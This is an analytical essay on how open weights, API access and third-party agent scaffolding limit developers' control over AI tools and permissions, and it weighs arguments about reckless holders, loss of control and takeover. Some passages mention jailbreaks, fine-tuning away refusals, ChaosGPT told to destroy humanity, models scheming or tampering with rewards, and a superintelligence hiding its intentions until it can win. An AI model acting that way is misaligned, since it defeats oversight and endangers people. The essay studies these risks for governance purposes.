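# Open Weights, Third-Party Scaffolding and the Limits of Developer Control over AI Affordances

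## Capability, affordances and who decides what a model can do

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To do anything else, such as booking flights or repairing software, it depends on other programs that read its output and act on it. Sometimes the company that trained the model runs those programs, but very often somebody else does, such as a business that pays for access, a hobbyist who has installed a free tool, or a person who has downloaded the model and runs it at home. A model's effects therefore depend both on its training, which determines what it is able to do, and on the tools, permissions and running time it gets from whoever deploys it, who may not be the developer.

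Several proposals for making AI safe would let models become more capable while people tightly limit the tools and permissions the models have. It is not obvious that anyone can maintain such limits. A developer that publishes its model's weights, or sells access to outsiders who write their own software around the model, lets others make some of the decisions about tools and permissions.

### Capability and affordance

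In 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, developed a vocabulary for these matters in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. The framework starts from an AI system's effects on the world and traces their causes backwards. Effects come from behaviours, meaning what the system outputs and in what context. Behaviours depend on the system's capabilities, its tendencies and what its surroundings let it do. The capabilities and tendencies come from the internal structure the system acquired in training, which comes from the computing power, algorithms and data used. People influence every link in this chain through their decisions about how to design the training, who gets access and when, how well to guard the system, and what rules institutions impose.

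Sharkey and colleagues most wanted to draw attention to a model's affordances, the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" available to it. These can include an internet connection, permission to edit files, a password, and a night of unattended running time. Together, the affordances that people have given a model make up the power they have granted it.

A system's capabilities can be divided into three types, according to which affordances are assumed. Its *absolute* capabilities are everything it could do under some hypothetical set of affordances. This is roughly what people mean by a model's capability when they don't qualify the term, since they have in mind what it can do if someone gives it suitable tools and opportunity. Its *contextual* capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Its *reachable* capabilities also include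 what it could do after using those affordances to obtain more. Contextual capabilities are a subset of reachable capabilities, which are a subset of absolute capabilities.

Some of their examples illustrate these distinctions. A trained chatbot stored on a disk that no computer has loaded has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual capability. A model that has learned to browse the web keeps that skill without an internet connection but cannot use it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a web browser it could find an online calculator, so six-digit addition was a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

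A model's tendencies, which Sharkey and colleagues call propensities, are distinct from its capabilities. Some chatbots usually decline to write abusive text but are still able to, as users demonstrate when they "jailbreak" one with a cleverly worded request. Training made these chatbots likely to refuse, but it didn't remove the underlying capability.

The framework treats absolute capability and available affordances as independent dimensions. Giving a system a new tool increases only its affordances, and the need for auditing rises with both. I suspect that much of the appeal of restraining power comes from a picture like this, since it suggests that a developer could increase a system's capability as much as it liked without increasing its affordances.

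The same paper gives reasons to doubt that capability and affordances stay independent. Expensive and highly capable systems attract thieves, and future ones may be able to copy themselves out of the developer's computers. Either way, the system gains affordances that nobody meant to grant, so Sharkey and colleagues expect capability and affordances to become correlated at the high end. A very capable system could also use a small affordance to gain larger ones. For example, a system that is good at manipulating people might get internet access through a single text terminal connected to a few researchers. Prompts can add capabilities too, as when documentation for hacking software, pasted into a system's instructions, teaches it a skill it lacked. Sharkey and colleagues count that as a change in capability, though it comes from whoever writes the prompt, long after training has ended. They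 conclude that developers should be careful about building highly capable systems at all, so their argument does not support building freely and restricting affordances later.

### The agent loop

Suppose two users of the same model each have a program whose tests are failing. The first has a chat window with no tools attached. The model can explain what is probably wrong and write a correction, but the user has to paste it into the right file and run the tests. The second has attached tools that run commands, read files and edit them. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers from the developer of the Claude models, describes such a case. Claude first requests a command that runs the tests, and three fail. It then requests the contents of the faulty file and the test file. Next it requests an edit and a second test run, and all three tests pass. Finally, it reports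 the fix in an ordinary sentence. The model's weights could be identical in both cases, but only the second user's copy has changed any files.

A scaffold, or harness, is software that feeds a model information, carries out the actions the model requests and keeps it running towards a goal. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that handles requests and determines when to stop. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for the whole layer around the model. The distinction matters little for questions of control, because one person can write or replace both parts. An agent framework is a reusable scaffold that others can install and connect to a model of their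 choice.

Stripped of detail, the loop runs as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model some text: the user's request, any standing instructions, the conversation so far, and a description of each available tool.
2. The model returns text. This may be a plain answer, or it may contain a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. Other software, usually the scaffold itself, reads the tool call and carries it out or refuses it.
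4. The scaffold adds the result, or the refusal, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it, or until the run hits a limit.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement, using a question about the weather in Paris as its example. The model returns a request for the weather tool with "Paris" filled in, the customer's application looks up the weather, and the model turns the result into a sentence.

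The tool-calling loop can also run without a company hosting the model. Ollama's *Tool calling*, the manual for a program that runs open models on a user's own machine, gives a short script in which Qwen3, a Chinese open model, calculates (11,434 + 12,341) × 412. The script lists two functions, one for addition and one for multiplication. If the model first outputs a call to the addition function, the script returns 23,775; the model can then call the multiplication function, and the script returns 9,795,300. Before running a function, the script checks that it is on the list. The user writes that list and could add a function that sends email or deletes files with a few more lines of code, without anyone's consent.

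Whoever runs the loop therefore decides which of the model's requests to carry out. Anthropic tells programmers who use its agent software that "you control whether those calls are allowed to execute". They can approve some tools in advance, block others, or have a person confirm each action. They can also cap the number of turns or the money spent, though neither is capped by default. A cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped the run described above before Claude edited the file. According to Anthropic, Claude typically responds to a refused request by trying a different approach or reporting that it could not proceed, so an operator who wants to prevent an outcome also has to consider other ways Claude could bring it about.

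Developers run part of the loop themselves. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic executes the requests on its own servers and limits how many rounds they may take. But it says "the vast majority" of tool-use traffic goes to tools that customers define and run in their own software. For those tools, the model receives a description and, later, a result, but never the code that produced it. A company that hosts the model can inspect the request and the reported result, but it cannot verify what the tool does.

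The person who runs the loop also has limited authority. They decide what the model may attempt, but some attempts succeed only if other people's systems allow them. A scaffold can carry out a request to transfer money only if a bank accepts the credentials, and a request to log into a server only if the server grants access.

Improving a model also increases what it can do with the permissions it already has. In 2023 Sharkey and colleagues judged that AI systems were too unreliable to make the most of scaffolding, and expected slightly more capable ones to do much better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cited an estimate that the complexity of software tasks agents complete was doubling about every seven months. An operator who gave a weak model command-line access and left the setting unchanged through several upgrades would have given the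 model much more power than at first, without ever deciding to.

### Weights, APIs and fine-tuning

Who can run the loop, and on what terms, depends on who holds the model. A modern model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights on a vast number of examples until the network produces useful output. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are a set of files, and anyone who has them can copy them and, with enough hardware, run the model.

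An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models "open source", but the term is loose because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and others reach the model only through a service. That service may be a finished product such as ChatGPT, a system that OpenAI built by combining models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, content filters and web access. It may also be an API, which lets other people's software send requests to a model that the developer hosts. Several access tiers lie between keeping a model entirely in-house and publishing everything.

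An outsider can build almost any scaffold around a model through an API, but every request still passes through the developer's computers, where the developer can record it, filter it or cut the customer off. Someone who runs downloaded weights sends the developer no requests to record or filter. Someone who obtained a closed model's weights through theft or a leak would be in much the same position. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) accordingly divides the work between deployment audits, which cover affordances that a developer grants on purpose, and security audits, which cover those it grants by accident.

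Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A hospital might use radiology images to adapt a general model to its own work. The same technique can remove a model's habit of refusing harmful requests. Some developers sell fine-tuning through an API and can monitor how customers use it, but someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model without going through the developer. Fine-tuning can also improve a model's capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method that greatly improved a language model's performance using between 0.1% and 1% of the computation used in its original training. A developer that publishes weights therefore lets other people change both the behavior it hoped to restrain and the capabilities it thought were settled.

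### The strategy and the objection to it

One safety strategy accepts that models will become more capable and tries to limit their power. People give even very capable models few tools, narrow permissions and short running times, and a human approves anything serious. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* relies partly on a similar distinction between capability and power. The objection is that the developer may not control these limits. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models "can be modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly", and a user can trivially disable any filter or monitor that the developer ships with the weights. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm,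 OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count. A developer's limits bind only those who depend on the developer, so on this view the least cautious actor with a copy determines how much power the model ends up with.

In this simple form, the objection assumes that the copies in circulation are capable enough to matter, that the limits trained into them are easily removed, that somebody wants to remove them, and that no bank, hosting company or court stands in the way. Reasoning about the least cautious actor can show what follows if thousands of people hold the same model, but not how reckless any of them are. A close reading of access terms shows which controls a developer has, though the developer may not use them. Experiments on released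 weights can prove that a safeguard is removable, but if it survives, they show only that those particular attackers did not remove it with the budget they had. Sharkey and colleagues noticed the same asymmetry in behavioural testing generally, where a test can show that a system has a capability but can never conclusively show that it lacks one.

Benchmarks that score open and closed models on the same tasks can estimate how long it takes before outsiders hold a comparable model, though Bengio and colleagues warn that results on such tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. Forecasts extend that estimate into the future but add assumptions, for instance about which companies will keep publishing weights. Finding out how people use the power to decide what a model can do requires observing them, and the record will be better for software that calls a developer's API than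 for models on private machines, which leave few traces. Past attempts to recall digital releases show what happens to copies already in circulation, although the analogy to model weights may not hold. Law and policy documents identify who besides the developer has the authority to refuse, but they are a weaker guide to how often anyone uses it. A worked timeline supplies no new facts, but it can test whether the months of delay are long enough for what a given strategy needs to do in that time.

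## The argument that the least cautious user sets the limit

The objection to relying on a developer's restraint rests on a short argument about the people who hold its model:

1. Many parties hold the model or can obtain it.
2. They differ in caution, and some will give it far more power than others would.
3. None of them can veto what another does with a copy.
4. So the most permissive holder sets the greatest power that the model receives anywhere.

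The conclusion is about the least cautious holder, so average caution doesn't matter. Suppose 9,999 out of 10,000 holders require approval before the model runs any command, and one requires none. Persuading the other 9,999 to be more careful would still leave one copy running without checks. The argument applies fully only to weights that people hold themselves. A developer that hosts a closed model can cut off a customer, so in that case the third premise is at least partly false.

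The premises also leave out the resources each holder can give a model. A hobbyist may be willing to hand over everything he owns, but that might be an email account, a few hundred pounds and a gaming computer. A bank that reviews most of its agent's actions could still grant it much more power. The limit depends on both permissiveness and resources, so the least cautious actor does not necessarily set it.

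### Rival developers and the unilateralist's curse

An earlier version of the argument was about people who build dangerous systems, not people who download them. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, to kill everyone. One is that graphics chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky wrote that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to, followed by "increasingly weak actors" with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power. If all the powerful developers held back together, he wrote, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

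Yudkowsky concluded that a developer achieves little by building a weak, safe system or by using a strong one only for safe tasks, because a less careful rival will catch up within months. He argued that the leader would instead have to carry out a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe AGI. His example was destroying all the world's graphics chips, which he called a mild overestimate of what was necessary. A developer that withholds power from its model, by giving it few tools and narrow permissions, could not use it for such an act.

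*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reappraisal on the forum LessWrong, judged the point about weak actors probably wrong, because the resources needed to train a leading model have grown exponentially since 2022 and governments could delay development for more than two years if they were serious about it. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had allowed for delay and denied only that restraint could last indefinitely, which is the better reading of the original. In any case, the rising cost of training offers little protection once a developer has published weights, because the people who download them don't have to pay it.

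The mathematics comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In one of the paper's examples, each of twenty nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but the twentieth thinks the benefits are larger and goes ahead, which affects the whole world.

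In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action as its true value, V*, plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, V* is negative, and an agent mistakenly acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. If N agents make independent errors, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With normally distributed errors, a standard deviation of 1, and a true value of −1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. The agents' estimates are right on average, but the action is taken whenever the highest estimate is positive, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

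Every agent in this model wants what is best for everyone, and whoever acts has made an honest mistake. The remedies that Bostrom and colleagues proposed depend on this. The agents can pool their information, defer to a majority vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, an agent who knows that three others could also act should go ahead only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds 1, while the only agent able to act would use a threshold of 0. A large group of American microbiologists cooperated in this way in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the following February.

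A reckless holder of the weights may never have estimated the harm to others, or may not care about it. A malicious one wants the harm, and better information could help him cause it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 to bring about the end of the world. Telling its members that they had overestimated the social benefits would not have dissuaded them. People who download weights are also anonymous to one another, so even the well-meaning ones cannot easily hold a vote as the microbiologists could.

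The unilateralist's curse also depends on the assumption that an action has the same value whoever takes it. This is roughly true of releasing sulphate particles but much less true of running an AI agent, where the result depends on the user's hardware, skill and access to other people's systems.

The unilateralist's curse fits the decision to publish weights better than the decision about how to use them, because only a few developers can publish a leading model and most of them believe they are doing good. Hendrycks and colleagues described a research team that releases a model with biological skills because it hopes to speed up medicine. Other teams may think the risk is too high, but the least cautious team decides for all of them. If that team has misjudged the risk, it has still given the model to thousands of people, some of whom may be reckless or malicious.

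### Working the formula

The formula works for recklessness and malice too if p stands for a choice of any kind and not only for a mistake. Let p be the chance that a given holder gives the model the fullest autonomy that he or she can, say within a year, and let n be the number of holders. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that somebody does is

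1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the probability p that a given holder grants full autonomy is 0.001, a value chosen for illustration and not measured, the chance that at least one of 1,000 holders does so is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 10,000 holders it is over 99.9%. It passes 50% at 693 holders, which is very few by the standards of software downloads.

When p is small, the result is very close to 1 − e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. It therefore depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of holders who grant full autonomy. That number is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

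If p falls to 0.0001 while the number of holders grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the chance stays at 63%. If p falls to one in a million, the chance with 10,000 holders is only about 1%. p could fall as a model spreads from enthusiasts to ordinary businesses, which have more to lose from a mistake. It could also rise if agents become so reliable that checking their work seems a waste of time. If 1,000 holders each make a fresh decision every year for ten years, the chance is the same as for 10,000 holders in one year.

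For a given average p, differences between independent holders increase the chance that at least one of them grants full autonomy. With 1,000 holders who each have a p of 0.001, that chance is 63%. It rises to 100% if one holder is certain to grant full autonomy and the others never would, even though the average p is still 0.001.

Correlated choices make it less likely that anyone will grant the model full autonomy. Suppose 10,000 people run the model through 50 agent frameworks, 200 people to each, and nobody changes the default settings. The 50 framework authors then decide how much autonomy the model gets. If each has a 0.001 chance of choosing a fully permissive default, the chance that at least one does is about 5%, but if one does, 200 people grant full autonomy at once.

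A shared influence has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that unattended agents become fashionable, and that p is 0.01 for every holder if they do and zero otherwise. The average p is still 0.001, but the chance that at least one holder grants full autonomy cannot exceed 10%, even with a million holders. If the fashion takes hold, about 100 of every 10,000 holders grant full autonomy.

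So the 99.9% figure depends on independence, which is a poor assumption for users who accept defaults. It is a better assumption for the few people the argument is about, who make the effort to remove every check.

### Full autonomy, serious harm and irreversible harm

People often treat three different conclusions as one: that somebody will give the model maximal autonomy, that this instance will do serious harm, and that nobody will be able to reverse the harm. The formula as worked so far supports only the claim about autonomy. To reach the others it needs further probabilities. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each fully autonomous instance has a 1% chance of doing serious harm, and that 1% of serious harms are irreversible. With p still at 0.001, the chances are:

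| Holders | Somebody grants full autonomy | Some instance does serious harm | Some harm is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

With 10,000 holders, somebody is almost certain to grant the model full autonomy, while the chance of irreversible harm is one in a thousand. With a million holders, serious harm is also close to certain. A critic and a defender of open weights could agree on every probability and still talk past each other, if one is thinking of full autonomy and the other of irreversible harm.

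The table treats the instances as independent, but all the copies share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. If there is a 1% chance that the model always turns destructive when it runs unchecked, and a 99% chance that it never does, then the chance of harm from this cause is at most 1%, even with a million holders. Shared weights don't limit the risk from differences between holders in the same way, because a model that is harmless when a hobbyist leaves it running overnight may be dangerous when used by somebody who wants a weapon.

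It is hard to dispute that somebody will grant an AI full autonomy. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, an anonymous developer had set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to "destroy humanity". Hendrycks and colleagues listed other motives, including a belief that AI should succeed humanity, resentment at losing a job to automation, and affection for a chatbot that its user thinks deserves freedom. The main objection to this step of the argument is that the people most willing to grant autonomy may have little access or few resources to give an AI.

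The step to serious harm is much weaker, because permissive holders often lack the computers to run many copies of a large model. A commenter on Dickson's *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), a post that applies the least-cautious-actor argument to published weights, wrote that open weights give weak rogue actors the model but "don't help with inference compute", the hardware needed to run it. Another replied that somebody who only wants instructions for a weapon, and some help when an experiment goes wrong, needs very little compute. Limited hardware is therefore a good objection to scenarios in which a fleet of agents takes over markets or networks, but a poor one when a single person wants advice.

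Permissive holders may also have weaker models than careful companies do, but fine-tuning can make a published model stronger after its release. A commenter on Dickson's post cited Llama 3 405B, which Meta published in July 2024. By February 2025, a new method allowed anyone to fine-tune it cheaply, on only 1,000 worked examples, into a model that reasons at length before it answers, which nobody could do when Meta decided to publish it. Even so, outsiders cannot easily keep pace with the leading developers. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), pointed out that early critics of openness had expected every holder to become a frontier laboratory in its own right. Instead, holders can use a leading model but lack the resources to improve on it.

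Other people will also resist a reckless user. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano (2022) argued that well-behaved AI systems can use up the "free energy" that a badly behaved one would need for explosive growth. For example, if careful companies have already used their own agents to find and repair flaws in their software, a reckless user's agent will find fewer machines to break into. On this view, many ordinary uses of AI reduce the opportunities for a badly behaved system, so the world does not need a single pivotal act. According to *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, Yudkowsky considers such measures far too weak.

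How well resistance works depends on the kind of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that in biology the attacker has the advantage, since an engineered disease could spread around the world before anyone had a defence. They noted that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the US population within 100 days of its detection. A defender with a better model can repair software in hours, but vaccinating a population takes much longer.

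Nobody can recall published weights, but some of the harm they cause can be repaired, including most of the damage from a wave of hacking. Alexander argued that small disasters will come before large ones. He expected AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he thought the first few deaths would lead governments to ban open weights. He acknowledged that attacks are so rare and AI progress so fast that there might be no attack between those two points. Another weakness is that a ban after the first disaster would slow new releases but would not remove existing copies. Alexander also made an exception for a superintelligent system that hides its intentions until it can win, since it would give no such warning. Yudkowsky had the same kind of case in mind when he wrote that humanity must succeed on the "first critical try".

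### Whether the laboratories' lead is enough

Dickson began by observing that almost all research on keeping control of AI assumes an operator who wants to keep control and will take at least basic precautions. Nobody can assume that about everyone who downloads a model. In August 2024 he visited Constellation, a research centre where many people work on the problem, and asked several of them why they were not more worried about open models.

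Their most common reply was that the best models inside the laboratories will stay well ahead of open ones, so any dangerous behaviour will appear in a laboratory first and the world will have time to react before an open model can do the same. Dickson called this position "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem". It assumes that developers will stop publishing weights, or that governments will make them stop, before the weights become dangerous, so it doesn't require every user to be careful.

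He answered that too many people would have to do the right thing in turn. A laboratory that found a problem would have to report it, yet even Anthropic, whose commitments he thought the strongest, had promised to publish summaries only for models it had deployed. Researchers would have to agree on what counts as a serious warning, but they had disagreed about experiments in 2024 in which models schemed against their operators or tampered with their own rewards. Other developers would then have to stop publishing open models. Even one refusal would leave the world exposed, since a single capable open model creates about the same risk as ten. Governments would have to stop any developers that refused, in every country, within a lag he put at about a year.

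Dickson doubted that governments could do this even if they tried. People could leak weights that developers had decided to withhold, and a state would need severe penalties and very intrusive surveillance to eliminate private copies. He did not recommend this and described himself as a supporter of open-source software.

He makes a good case that the laboratories' lead only provides extra time, and that no one had settled how to use it. However, his evidence on how laboratories and governments behave is from early 2025, and their policies could change. He is less convincing on what happens after a dangerous model gets out. He argues that somebody will attempt every possible use of AI agents at least once, and that a single loss of control could be catastrophic for the whole world. The first claim is plausible, but we cannot infer from it how likely such an attempt is to succeed. A commenter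 who works on control techniques objected that the world is better off if the more powerful developers keep control of their models, even when others do not, because those models can defend against the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources.

Dickson's *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, from February 2026, returns to the subject and quotes a stronger form of the reply. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had told Dickson that a minor laboratory might in 2028 publish a model equal to a leading one from February 2027. By then, Kokotajlo thought, an "army of superintelligences" working with American intelligence agencies would probably find any terrorists who used it to build a biological weapon. This implies that a state with much stronger AI could still veto what a holder does, even though the developer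 no longer can.

Dickson objected that such a veto would mean monitoring most users of open models worldwide within about two years, that other countries would not accept it, and that *AI 2027* never mentions it. He also thought the order of events was wrong, because models were already beginning to help with dangerous biology while the superintelligent defenders did not exist.

A defence like Kokotajlo's is also hard to reconcile with a strategy of withholding power from AI. The defending systems would need access to intelligence data and the authority to act quickly on what they found, so people would have to give the most capable models some of the largest powers available. A developer that tightly restricts its best model cannot also rely on it to police everyone else's. Narrower defences, such as looking for software flaws and reporting them to a human, are more compatible with restraint.

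### Howard's objection: restriction concentrates power

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, responded to proposals to license the development of advanced models. He argued that letting fewer people have a model, the obvious remedy if the trouble is that too many people hold it, would make things worse.

Howard accepted much of the argument about permissive users. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its owner will not use it for harm. The only way to prevent misuse, he argued, is therefore to keep people away from the model itself and offer them a narrow service instead. But whoever has full access can fine-tune the model, study its internal workings and use it to build better ones, while everybody else can do only what the service allows. If AI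 becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing fear, that difference becomes enormous, and people who want power will do what they must to get full access. They can train their own model, which he priced at about $100 million, steal one, or work their way into the companies and government departments that control access. He predicted a society of "haves" and "have-nots", with organised crime among the haves.

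Restriction lowers n but may raise p, because those who still get the model have the most money or the fewest scruples. If ten thousand ordinary holders each have p = 0.0001, the chance that at least one grants full autonomy is 63%. With twenty holders at p = 0.05, the chance is 64%, and each of the twenty probably has far more resources to give the model. These numbers are also invented, but they show that reducing the number of holders is not enough if it mainly excludes careful people.

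Few people on the other side deny that concentrated control of AI is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority could lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime, and Dickson called open models one of the few checks on the leading laboratories. Bostrom and colleagues had a more general worry about their own principle that people should defer to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. If nobody could act without permission, leaks like his would be prevented along with attacks like Aum Shinrikyo's.

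Howard's claim that wide access is also safer is weaker. He wrote that most people will use AI "to create, and to protect", and that a whole society with full access will find and counter threats better than a handful of employees at one company. That is persuasive for software, where thousands of people can look for the same flaw and one repair protects everyone. It is much less persuasive for an attack that spreads faster than anybody can respond. The least-cautious-actor argument still applies there, because one person can release the attack even if most people have good intentions.

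He wanted governments to regulate what people do with models instead of who may develop them. Users would be liable for harm, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and in some cases pass a safety check first. He thought that securing dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, would be hard but much easier than policing all the world's computers. This would give the owners of laboratories and power stations a veto that a model's developer no longer has. It would not help against an attack that needs nothing from them, and liability is unlikely to deter someone who expects to die or remain anonymous.

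## What each form of access leaves in the developer's hands

A developer's ability to block uses of its model depends on how people access it. Several common arrangements fall between a ChatGPT account, which OpenAI can close at any time, and model weights saved on someone's hard drive, which OpenAI cannot access.

### From release to structured access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of access, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. A fully closed system is available only inside the organisation that built it, and outsiders may not know it exists. The other five levels, in order of increasing openness, are gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website or app, API access, downloadable weights, and fully open systems, whose developers also publish the training data and code. More open systems are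 easier for outsiders to study but harder for the developer to control.

Staged release is a plan for moving between levels of access. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it and its partners studied possible harms. Such a plan can fail, as it did in 2022 when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

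Solaiman's levels describe what a developer releases. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) had focused on what users can then do. Shevlane pointed out that a model's weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Structured access lets people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information.

Shevlane argued that releasing a model but withholding some of the information is a poor way to control its use. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could either get no text at all or find replacement code online and get everything, including offensive text.

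Structured access needs two kinds of control. *Use controls* determine who may use the system and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could leave medicine out of the training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering the system, or building their own version, to get around the use controls. Both work best when the model stays on the developer's computers. Shevlane described ways to protect a model on a user's machine, such as encrypting the weights so they work only with a secret key, but called this "an uphill struggle".

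His main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API. Outside programmers needed OpenAI's approval for the applications they built. OpenAI did not want them to build open-ended chatbots, though it would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions, and it could check incoming prompts to see whether an application had gone beyond its description. OpenAI now publishes instructions for connecting its models to any suitable server on the public internet. Offering a model through an API does not by itself oblige a developer to give up control over tools; OpenAI chose to let its customers build much more than it once did.

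Howard's complaint that restriction concentrates power can be made against structured access, and Shevlane partly accepted it. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, so that companies would not have to decide alone. He also argued that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to use it but no say over how anybody else does. That is a good reply to people who equate open weights with democracy, but it is less persuasive to someone who expects the government to abuse its power over access.

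### Which controls survive

Solaiman treated the API as a single level, which made sense when most users sent text and got text back. For agents, it matters a great deal who runs the tools, so the table below splits API access by who runs them. It also adds fine-tuning, cloud hosting and theft. "Technology" means the developer can enforce a limit through computers it controls, "contract" means it relies on somebody else to keep a promise, and "lost" means it can normally do neither. The entries follow from who runs each part of the system, and individual contracts may differ.

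| Form of access | Choosing tools | Setting permissions | Limiting running time | Seeing whole sessions | Identifying users | Patching | Revoking access | Withdrawing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Technology | Technology | Technology | Technology | Technology | Technology | Technology | Technology |
| Developer's own app or agent | Technology | Technology | Technology | Technology | Technology | Technology | Technology | Technology |
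| API, tools on developer's servers | Technology | Technology | Technology | Technology | Technology for customers, contract for their users | Technology | Technology | Technology |
| API, tools on customer's machine | Contract | Contract | Technology, in part | Technology, in part | Technology for customers, contract for their users | Technology | Technology | Technology |
| Fine-tuning API | Contract | Contract | Technology, in part | Technology, in part | Technology for customers, contract for their users | Technology, in part | Technology | Technology |
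| Closed weights run by a cloud company | Contract | Contract | Contract | Contract | Contract | Contract | Contract | Contract |
| Gated download | Contract | Contract | Lost | Lost | Technology, at download only | Contract | Contract | Contract |
| Open weights | Contract | Contract | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Contract | Lost |
| Stolen copy | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

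The developer's control over tools and permissions changes most when they move to the customer's machine, well before anyone outside has the weights. The developer can still monitor use, issue patches and revoke access at that point. When a cloud company runs the weights, those abilities depend on the developer's contract with that company. Once users hold their own copies, the developer cannot see what they do with them.

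"Technology" in the table means that a developer could use a control, but the developer often lets the customer decide. Some limits are also weaker than they sound. For example, when Claude uses tools on Anthropic's servers, a cap on the number of rounds interrupts the work, but Anthropic tells customers they can send the conversation back and let the model continue.

A developer's limit on running time is even weaker if the customer runs the agent loop, because the developer cannot stop the customer's program. It can only refuse to supply the model's next response or limit how many responses each customer gets, though that is usually enough to halt an agent.

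### An agent that sends email and spends money

Suppose the owner of a small firm wants an agent to read the firm's inbox, reply to suppliers and pay their invoices overnight, when nobody is awake to approve its actions.

If the model is still in **internal use**, the owner cannot have this agent. The developer's staff could build one, and the developer could block any part of it. However, the people who set the limits work for the same company as the people who might want to remove them, so the controls are only as strict as the company chooses to make them.

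Among **developers' own agents**, OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, come close to what the owner wants. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that each agent has its own cloud computer and browser and can work around the clock, but reads the user's connected apps with read-only tools when it looks for ways to help without being asked. One early tester's agent noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

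Spending works similarly. OpenAI's Wallet feature completes purchases with the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), so a sleeping owner would have to wake up to approve a payment. OpenAI set that rule, and it also decided who could have the feature and when. It first offered Wallet in November to a limited number of American adults on its Pro plan (Slashdot, 2026, *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You*), and extended it to American Plus users in December.

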